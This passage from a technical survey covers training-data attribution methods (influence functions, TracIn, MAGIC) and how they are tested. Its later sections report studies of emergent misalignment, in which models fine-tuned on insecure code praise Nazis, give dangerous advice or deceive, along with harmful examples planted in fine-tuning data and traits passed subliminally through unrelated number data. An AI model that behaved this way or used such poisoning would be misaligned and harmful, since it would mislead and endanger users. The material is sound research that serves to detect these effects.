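$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_i\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i)$$

Unrolled differentiation includes what later training does to an early change. If the model used $z$ at step $s$ of $T$, the estimated effect of removing it from that step is

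$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $t$. In the example each later step halves the earlier change. The estimated change in the final prediction is $0.5\times0.125\times(-10)$ for the first 10 and $0.5\times0.25\times(-5)$ for the second. Both equal −0.625, which is exactly the effect of skipping either step.

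MAGIC computes this kind of derivative exactly for a whole training run. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final model weights and carries it backwards through the run, recording at each step how much the weight of each example in the batch affected that loss. Adding up these effects for one example gives its metagradient, the derivative of the query's loss with respect to that example's weight in training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such calculation is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training examples. However, the prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores, so it can't represent a case where two examples contain the same fact and the model loses it only if both are removed.

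Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report that their method, MAGIC, needs three to five times as much computation as training the model once to handle one query on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC needs more computation with every further query, while the other two need roughly the same amount however many there are, so MAGIC suits someone who has to explain a single output.

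### Testing the estimates

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query's loss, $f(S_j)$.
3. Use the attribution method to predict each loss, $g(S_j)$, without training.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the real losses, and average over queries:

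$$\text{LDS}=\text{corr}\big(\text{rank}\,g(S_j),\ \text{rank}\,f(S_j)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Because only the ranking counts, a method can score 1 with predictions a thousand times too large. The test also gives little evidence of how accurate the method is for single examples, since each subset leaves out many at once.

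When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the best existing methods scored about 0.25. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a linear estimate becomes less accurate further from the full training set.

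MAGIC leads partly because Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions for one specific model, with its initial weights and data order fixed, while TRAK and EK-FAC estimate the average over many possible training runs. The comparison is still useful because estimates for the specific model are usually the right ones for explaining its output.

### What influence functions track in deep networks

Influence function estimates match the results of retraining well for logistic regression, where training has a single best solution, but often don't for deep networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides this discrepancy into five parts.

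- Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence function starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained weights.
- Most training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the weights whether or not an example is missing.
- The derivative is only a straight-line approximation.
- The calculation of $H^{-1}$ is approximate too.

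They measured each part of the discrepancy by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from networks trained on several kinds of data. Most of the discrepancy came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. The straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse added little.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions answer a different question fairly accurately. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response:

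$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_iD_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1N\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the trained weights, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The formula describes the trained model after an adjustment that makes it worse on $z$ while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three measured effects on the loss for handwritten digits.

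| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance. Rank correlations with the proximal response were also lower for some networks, down to 0.52 for LeNet. Even so, the difference between the last column and the other two is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

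A high influence score supports the claim that the trained model's answer would change if someone undid only what it learned from this document. It doesn't show that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen the document, because a model trained from scratch might have learned the same thing elsewhere. Bae and colleagues argue that the first kind of change, the proximal response, is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. They think it is sometimes the better measure, since retraining a half-trained network mixes the effect of removing the example with that of further training.

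### Retraining noise

Leave-one-out effects are themselves hard to measure, because training is partly random. K and Søgaard trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 examples. They computed every example's leave-one-out effect, then repeated the experiment with different initial weights. The two sets of effects had an average correlation of 0.043. Influence functions were no more stable, at 0.023, while the checkpoint version of TracIn reached 0.78. But some of the most stable methods were among the worst at detecting examples that K and Søgaard had corrupted.

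Removing one of 1,000 examples from such an easy task has a tiny effect, which the noise can easily hide. Suppose the loss on a query varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a document raises the loss by 0.001 on average. An analyst would need about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. Using the same random seeds for both sets of runs can reduce the noise. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up data attribution, used matched seeds for GPT-2 small with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences. Testing 50 removals with 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs.

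Noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on random halves of three datasets, with 20 to 40 seeds per half. They calculated $\lambda$ (here unrelated to damping), which is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of data. If a test averages $R$ retrainings per subset, then

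$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

This holds for ordinary correlation and approximately for rank correlation. We can use their median values of $\lambda$ to calculate the highest score a perfect method could get.

| Dataset and model | $\lambda$ | One retraining per subset | Five retrainings per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
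| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 could mean a mediocre method or a good method measured by a noisy test. Vary and colleagues show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Both language models started from pretrained weights, which probably reduces the noise, so it may be higher for models trained from scratch.

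Averaging over seeds shows how a training example affects a typical model, but it can hide an important effect on how much models vary. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different example barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An explanation of an unusual output might need to cite an example like the second, because it affects how likely a model is to end up far from the average.

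### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the training run avoid some of this noise but have other errors. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) compared these methods' estimates with the real effect of removing an example from one training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged.

The largest avoidable error came from the usual formula's assumption of plain gradient steps. Most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and calculated each formula's rank correlation with the real effects.

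| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The remaining error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse. It also accumulates over the steps that follow the example. In small image networks, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly near the end of training but much less accurately near the beginning. This could bias an explanation toward late examples, because an analyst who cites only examples with reliable scores will mostly cite those, even if early data mattered more.

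In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite but gave an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. In a larger model, with 152 million parameters, the LDS for 100-step windows of training was 0.86 to 0.99.

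These results are consistent with the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported, because MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight has a steady, predictable effect. They say standard training often lacks this property and has to be modified. When Lee and colleagues tried one such modification, stronger damping in the optimiser, the model no longer learned arithmetic. For now, exact influence scores are credible for fine-tuning and short stretches of pretraining. Nobody has validated them for a single document's effect over the full pretraining of a large language model.

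### Groups of examples

Estimates for groups are even less accurate, because the effects of examples don't add up. In the four-number model, the joint effect was three times the single effect. With two copies of a fact, the joint effect was 1, although the single effect was 0. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger percentage of the data.

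Even so, a group of training examples is often a better cause to cite than a single example. Lee and colleagues' training data was half web text and half arithmetic, with the arithmetic in four families: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", explanations in words, and short pieces of code. When they scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings of individual blocks correlated at 0.09 at most. The pattern across families was much more stable. Worked examples and single facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of the 5% most helpful blocks, and were over-represented by about as much among the 5% most harmful.

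The helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled, so the average score in both families was close to zero. An analyst who added up the scores would have concluded that neither family mattered much. Lee and colleagues then continued training from a checkpoint where the model solved 17 of 200 test problems, removing one family at a time and averaging over three seeds.

| What they removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
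|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn the answer format. The experiment still supports the explanation "the model learned this from worked examples" far better than any score supports citing any one of them. The experiment took 18 continued training runs, including three without web text, and testing the blocks one by one would have taken far more.

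## Checking whether influential examples are relevant

Suppose a model says that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and an influence method ranks a report on the weather in Warsaw above every document that states the fact. The ranking could be correct, because the report may have made "Warsaw" a more likely answer to any question about cities. But few readers would accept the report as the source of the answer, because they expect a relevant document, one that contains the fact, construction or method the answer relies on. Anyone can check relevance by reading the document, but influence depends on what training on the document did to the weights, so a document can have one without the other.

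### Early findings in large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that the influential documents for larger models were more abstractly related to the output. They also found that influence fell almost to zero when a document gave the key phrases in the opposite order to the query. A reader would accept "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as the source whether the prompt mentions Warsaw or Poland first. The low score may still be correct, since Berglund and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

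Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured relevance and influence separately. Their influence method, TrackStar, compares gradients after correcting for curvature and scaling every gradient to the same length. They compared it mainly with BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s that scores a document by the query words it contains, with rarer words counting more. For each of 5,415 facts, both methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Typically, only two or three of those sentences stated the fact.

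BM25 was better at finding the sentences that stated the fact. TrackStar was better on a "tail-patch" test, which gives the finished model one more training step on a retrieved sentence and measures how much the right answer's probability rises. This test somewhat favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step is close to a product of gradients, which is roughly what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures the effect of adding a sentence at the end of training, not the effect of leaving it out of training. The two kinds of ranking became more similar as models got larger and trained on more text.

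Scores in such tests depend heavily on the number of candidates. TRAK, an older influence method, scored 0.401 when the candidates included about 300 wrong sentences per fact, but 0.001 when they included all 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always ranked first.

For reasoning questions, the relevant document may demonstrate a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A document that influenced one slope calculation usually influenced others. The top documents for these questions often used code or formulas to show how to find a slope. The numerical answers almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere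 in the sample. An explanation could reasonably cite a document that teaches the slope formula, even if that document contains neither the question nor the answer.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter one. This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that influence and relevance converge as models get larger. However, the two models shared only 16 of the 40 factual questions, and some documents containing the answers were probably outside the sample.

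### Removing a property and retraining

A document can seem relevant to a reader even if the model learned nothing from it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore retrained models to check.

1. Find the training sentences that have a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and remove them.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains.
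3. Test both on pairs of a right and a wrong sentence, and keep the pairs that only the full model gets right.
4. Rank a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence on those pairs, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They studied four grammatical constructions and a set of facts. For a fact, the property is that a sentence names both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model had to prefer the right answer to all the alternatives in three phrasings, which partly explains the low accuracy on facts. The table gives results for the largest models, with the precision of the best influence method in each row.

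| Property | Right / wrong | Accuracy before and after removal | Pairs or facts lost | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% → 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% → 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% → 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
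| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% → 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | – | 18.8% → 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 20.5% → 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

All these shares are probably far above chance. If 1,000 sentences in the sample named both entities, ten sentences picked at random would include one of them about 0.2% of the time. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian from small matrices, did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts.

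The highest figure, 86%, is for existential "there" sentences, whose removal mattered least. The model trained without them still got 91.3% of the pairs right, so that figure covers only the 69 pairs it lost. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences, and in a hand-checked sample it found 78% of those it should have. The figure for negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that usually need a negation) is based on 33 pairs. When they scored sentences by average instead of total log-probability, only eight of these pairs remained and precision fell to 28%, while precision for reflexives rose to 46%.

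Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so some of the lost pairs may also reflect random differences between training runs. The model trained without reflexives lost 354 pairs but gained 103 that the full model got wrong. The filtered Wikipedia model gained 158 facts, some of which the researchers attribute to the removal of competing answers. The models were also small, with at most 356 million parameters and 5.6 billion training tokens, so the percentages may not hold for current language models.

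### Influence on the right answer minus the wrong one

The shares in the table come from a contrastive score. For a training sentence $z$, a right sentence $s^+$ and a wrong one $s^-$, it is

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

Suppose the training example "The boy hurt his knee" has an influence of 0.6 on "The boy hurt himself" and 0.5 on "The boy hurt herself", because it supports the words those two sentences share. Suppose "He blamed himself" has influences of 0.4 and 0.1 on the same sentences. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence puts "The boy hurt his knee" first. Ranking by the contrastive score, which is the difference between the two influences, puts "He blamed himself" first, with 0.3 against 0.1.

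For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, subtraction gave a similar ranking to influence on the right sentence alone. For reflexives and negative polarity items, subtraction found many more sentences with the property. Ranking by the wrong sentence alone worked less well than ranking by the right one, probably because "herself" is only one of many possible mistakes.

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that analysts outside such tests rarely have a matched wrong sentence or know which answer is correct. Explaining an output is easier because the question already includes a foil. The analyst can subtract the influence on the foil from the influence on the answer the model gave, whether or not that answer was correct. With the standard influence formula, the result is the influence on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If both answers are single tokens, that difference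 equals their logit difference, so the analyst can use either training examples or components to explain the same metric.

### What a keyword search can find

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, compared with 30% for the best influence method. It matched the best method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else. The perfect score is weak evidence that BM25 can find causes, because Sindlinger and colleagues identified the reflexive sentences by looking for words such as "himself". BM25 searches for keywords, and the contrast between "himself" and "herself" gives it one of those words to match.

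The same subtraction makes BM25 perform worse elsewhere. When "Paris is in France" is compared with "Paris is in Germany", "Paris" cancels out and BM25 searches for "France" alone. A sentence about French cheese can then score as highly as one that names both places. BM25 did much better on facts when it searched with only the correct sentence.

A keyword search such as BM25 is a useful baseline because it doesn't use the model, so it returns the same documents whether or not the model has learned the fact. If an influence method's results are no more relevant than BM25's, relevance is no reason to prefer the influence method, which takes more compute. Justifying its use would then require retraining or a similar test of the documents' effects on the model.

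### The influential examples without the property

Most of the influential sentences without the grammatical property were still related to it. For reflexives, they included sentences like the one about the boy's knee, where "his" also has to agree with "boy". For negative polarity items, many contained a negation or a polarity word, but not both.

The results for facts were less reassuring. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the fact's two entities and 19% named both. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", and most of these mentioned a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to the rescaling of gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. A few sentences expressed the relation but not the fact, for example by naming the capital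 of another country.

The low precision on facts is partly due to how hits were defined. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the corpus. But they counted only sentences with both names as hits. Some of the 66% may therefore be part of the text whose removal made the model lose the fact.

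### Changing one property of the corpus at a time

It is hard to tell why a method fails on natural text, where one fact may appear in a single document and another in thousands, alongside many similar sentences about something else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark that varies these conditions separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. One task teaches that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and another teaches rules for sending objects to different queues.

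On the function task, they increased the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors, which copied the format of the query but described other functions, reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. The number of facts had less effect. BM25 did well throughout, though the unusual function names made its task easy.

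Removing any one of the 50 documents about a fact should change little, so low scores for all 50 aren't necessarily wrong. It is harder to justify ranking them below documents about other functions, a mistake Yu and colleagues traced to two steps in the usual calculation.

Averaging influence scores over all the tokens in a document can rank a relevant document below an irrelevant one. Suppose that 5 tokens in a 100-token document state the relevant fact and score 2 each, while the other 95 score −0.1 each. The document's average is 0.005, lower than that of an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.02. Averaging only the five highest scores in each document gives 2 for the relevant document and 0.02 for the irrelevant one.

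The other problem is the loss. If the model gives a training token probability $p$, the usual cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ and the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ have gradients that differ by a simple factor:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

For a token the model predicts with probability $p=0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The tokens the model has learned best therefore contribute least to the score, even if they state the fact in question. In one document about a queue rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the objects. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome, and the document rose from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

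On the function task with distractors, a simple product of gradients had a recall of 0.01 with the usual calculation. Recall rose to 0.30 with the ten best tokens, 0.35 with log-odds and 1.00 with both.

Yu and colleagues also used a retraining test on another benchmark to check whether the scores track causes better, which the gains in relevance alone wouldn't show. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far its factual accuracy fell. With TRAK's ranking, accuracy fell by 8% under the older loss and by 40% under log-odds. With EK-FAC's, the drop grew from 30% to 46% when they used both changes. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, so log-odds seems to be the more general improvement.

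Using log-odds conflicts somewhat with the theory, because the model was trained on cross-entropy. If the model already predicts a document almost perfectly, giving that document slightly more weight now would hardly change the model, so the cross-entropy score is correctly low. But someone asking for an explanation usually wants to know which document the model learned the fact from, and the retraining test suggests that log-odds answers that better. The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning, and the new benchmark covers only one-token answers.

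### Influence on a concept

People often want to explain a trait, such as why a model gives cruel advice. Influence on the exact words of one cruel answer may mostly reflect its incidental content. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer's loss with the activation of a concept. The concept is a direction $v$ in activation space, such as one associated with "evil" answers or a sparse-autoencoder feature. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on a query $x$, the score is

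$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a_\ell(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)$$

With the minus sign, examples that strengthen the concept get positive scores.

In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by topic. Ordinary influence functions favoured generic topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept influence favoured topics including slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. These came mostly from the half of the training data that contained harmful opinions.

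They tested the rankings by removing examples and retraining. Half of each of the four fine-tuning sets was harmless, and the other half was bad in a narrow way, such as flawed medical advice or insecure code. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Removing the examples that concept influence ranked highest reduced the "evil" trait more reliably than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. For insecure code, training on the full set gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small selection of the most influential examples gave a score roughly ten times as high.

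Kowal and colleagues also derive cheaper versions. Leaving out the Hessian and assuming that a change in one input's activation carries over directly to another's leads to a comparison of two activations:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. The fastest version drops the second term and scores 1,000 examples in 57 seconds instead of 1,170 seconds. It can give a high score to an answer the model would have given anyway, even though the model has little to learn from it. This version did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the bad data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics. It gave the best results of all the methods on real conversations collected for training assistants.

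Other work also suggests that activations are a good guide to broad traits. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted harmful examples in fine-tuning data, which raised the rate of harmful answers in three models from at most 11% to at least 99%. Planted examples made up no more than 4% of the top ten under standard influence functions, but over 99% under a score that compares the activation at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the start of the answer. The planted examples clearly caused the behaviour as a group, but a method that only recognises harmful text could also pass this test. Yu and colleagues found that similarity between final-layer activations alone was a poor guide to which document taught an invented fact.

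With a concept target, an analyst asks why a trait is so strong instead of why the model produced particular words. The answer helps to explain the output only if the concept's direction contributed to that output, so the analyst should first change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes.

### Errors, or evidence of how models learn

When a method ranks a document as influential but the document doesn't state the fact, the method may be wrong, or the document may have helped the model in a way readers don't expect. There is good evidence for both possibilities.

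The verbless sentences in the Wikipedia results look like mistakes, since rescaling gradients moves short texts up the ranking regardless of their effect on the model. The log-odds results are stronger evidence that the usual rankings miss real causes, because changing the loss made removing the top documents much more damaging.

Models seem to learn facts partly from text that doesn't state them. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove every sentence naming both entities in a fact, but the filtered model still learned 398 (60%) of the 659 supported facts that the full Wikipedia model learned. They also cite work by Nadkarni and colleagues in which removing such sentences only partly prevented models from learning the facts. Chang and colleagues found that many influential passages reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question needs. A model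 that tends to answer with well-known cities can sometimes get a capital right without training on text that identifies it as the capital.

Retraining can settle whether influential examples are relevant, but subtracting their influence on a foil can't, because a weather report from Warsaw can also favour "Warsaw" over "Prague". An analyst could remove only the sentences that name both Warsaw and Poland, then only the influential ones that name a single entity, and compare each result with removing the same number of random sentences. If the model loses the fact when the single-entity sentences are removed, they belong in the explanation, even if they look irrelevant. Without such a test, it is safer to describe a document that states the fact as a possible source and a weather report as a high-scoring example of unknown significance.

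## Citing rewards, labels and training stages

Individual training examples are the right causes to cite when a few of them caused most of the behavior, as with those that Li and colleagues planted in fine-tuning data. But if 6,000 examples share the same flaw, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. It may then be better to cite the property they share, a label (the answer the model learned to give), a reward, or a whole stage of training.

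### Changing one factor and training again

| Candidate cause | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The answers in the training data | The prompts |
| Property shared by a dataset | That property, in every example | Everything else in the examples |
| Reward | One term of the reward | The other terms, the prompts and the starting weights |
| Training stage | Skip the stage, or compare checkpoints from before and after it | Everything earlier |

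These tests usually need far fewer runs than tests that remove one document, because the effects are larger. Suppose the rate of a bad behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and dropping a reward lowers it by 20 points. Comparing three runs with the reward to three without it estimates that drop with a standard error of about 4 points.

Comparing checkpoints requires no retraining if the developer saved the model before and after the stage. The comparison shows when the behaviour appeared, but if the stage changed the data, the rewards and the prompt format, it can't show which change was responsible. It also can't rule out that any further training would have had the same effect. To test that, the analyst needs a second model that went through a harmless stage of similar length.

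### Insecure code and the intent behind it

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after being fine-tuned on code with security flaws. This was the first report of emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated topics. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original training set and its two controls.

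| Training set | User's request | Model's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | None found at first |

The secure set pairs the same requests with secure code, so its result rules out coding requests as a sufficient cause. In the educational set, the answers are still insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate reason. Its result suggests that insecure code isn't sufficient either, and that the model has to supply it to someone who didn't ask for it. Betley and colleagues hypothesized that a legitimate request explains the code without any malicious intent.

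The rate of misaligned answers depends on the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Later work has weakened the conclusion about intent. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the educational set. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt was worded like the training requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. The stated purpose therefore seems to limit where misalignment appears in GPT-4.1 instead of preventing it, though in GPT-4o the same wording produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

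Nadaf compared the insecure and educational sets in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on educational code did. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. This is one researcher's result on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that the intent effect holds for every model.

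The evidence that the answers matter is broader. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. They left out test questions from the training domain, since a model trained on bad medical advice would give more of it. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. However, each model had only one training run per dataset. Good answers also differ from bad ones in both content and implied intent, so the controls can't separate the effects of the two.

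Domingues and colleagues also scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. An explanation of one deceptive answer should therefore use the change in deception as its target metric, not the overall rate.

Gradients can partly recover the connection between the code and the harmful answers. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of secure and insecure examples with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure example, the insecure one's gradient is closer to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. The secure examples lack both the flaws and the bad intent, so the comparison doesn't show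 which of these the gradients reflect. Similar gradients are also weak evidence of a cause. In Nadaf's experiment, a first training step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers more directly than a first training step on insecure code.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a more general objection by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. They recommend mixing in harmless data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions. It rose to 22.3% when a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) asked for answers as a Python string.

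They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero, but with the Python prompt it was still 0.41%, compared with 0% for a model without the fine-tuning. Before concluding that a stage had no effect or that a later stage undid its effect, an analyst should include prompts that resemble the training data in the checkpoint comparison.

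### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An analyst who reads the insecure code can at least see what is wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data has no visible connection to the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love cats."
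2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

A student model trained only on numbers from a teacher model that had been told to love cats sometimes acquires the same preference. Neither a careful reader nor a keyword search would find the cause in any example, so the explanation has to cite the source of the data, the teacher with its cat prompt. An analyst can test this by training a second student on numbers from the same teacher without the prompt.

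A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a student network has two weights, both 0. Its output on number tasks is $w_1+w_2$, and its preference for cats is $w_2$. The teacher is a copy with $w_2=1$, so it outputs 1 on number tasks. The student trains only on number tasks, and gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on number tasks and has half of the teacher's preference for cats. If a different network stored its preference for cats in a third weight that number tasks don't use, the same training would not change that preference.

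This fits the finding that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of topics. So this kind of cause is still possible when the teacher and student have different base models.

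The mechanism is still disputed. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train such a vector on data from a prompted teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. If so, the fine-tuning method is another cause of the transfer, and an analyst should vary it too.

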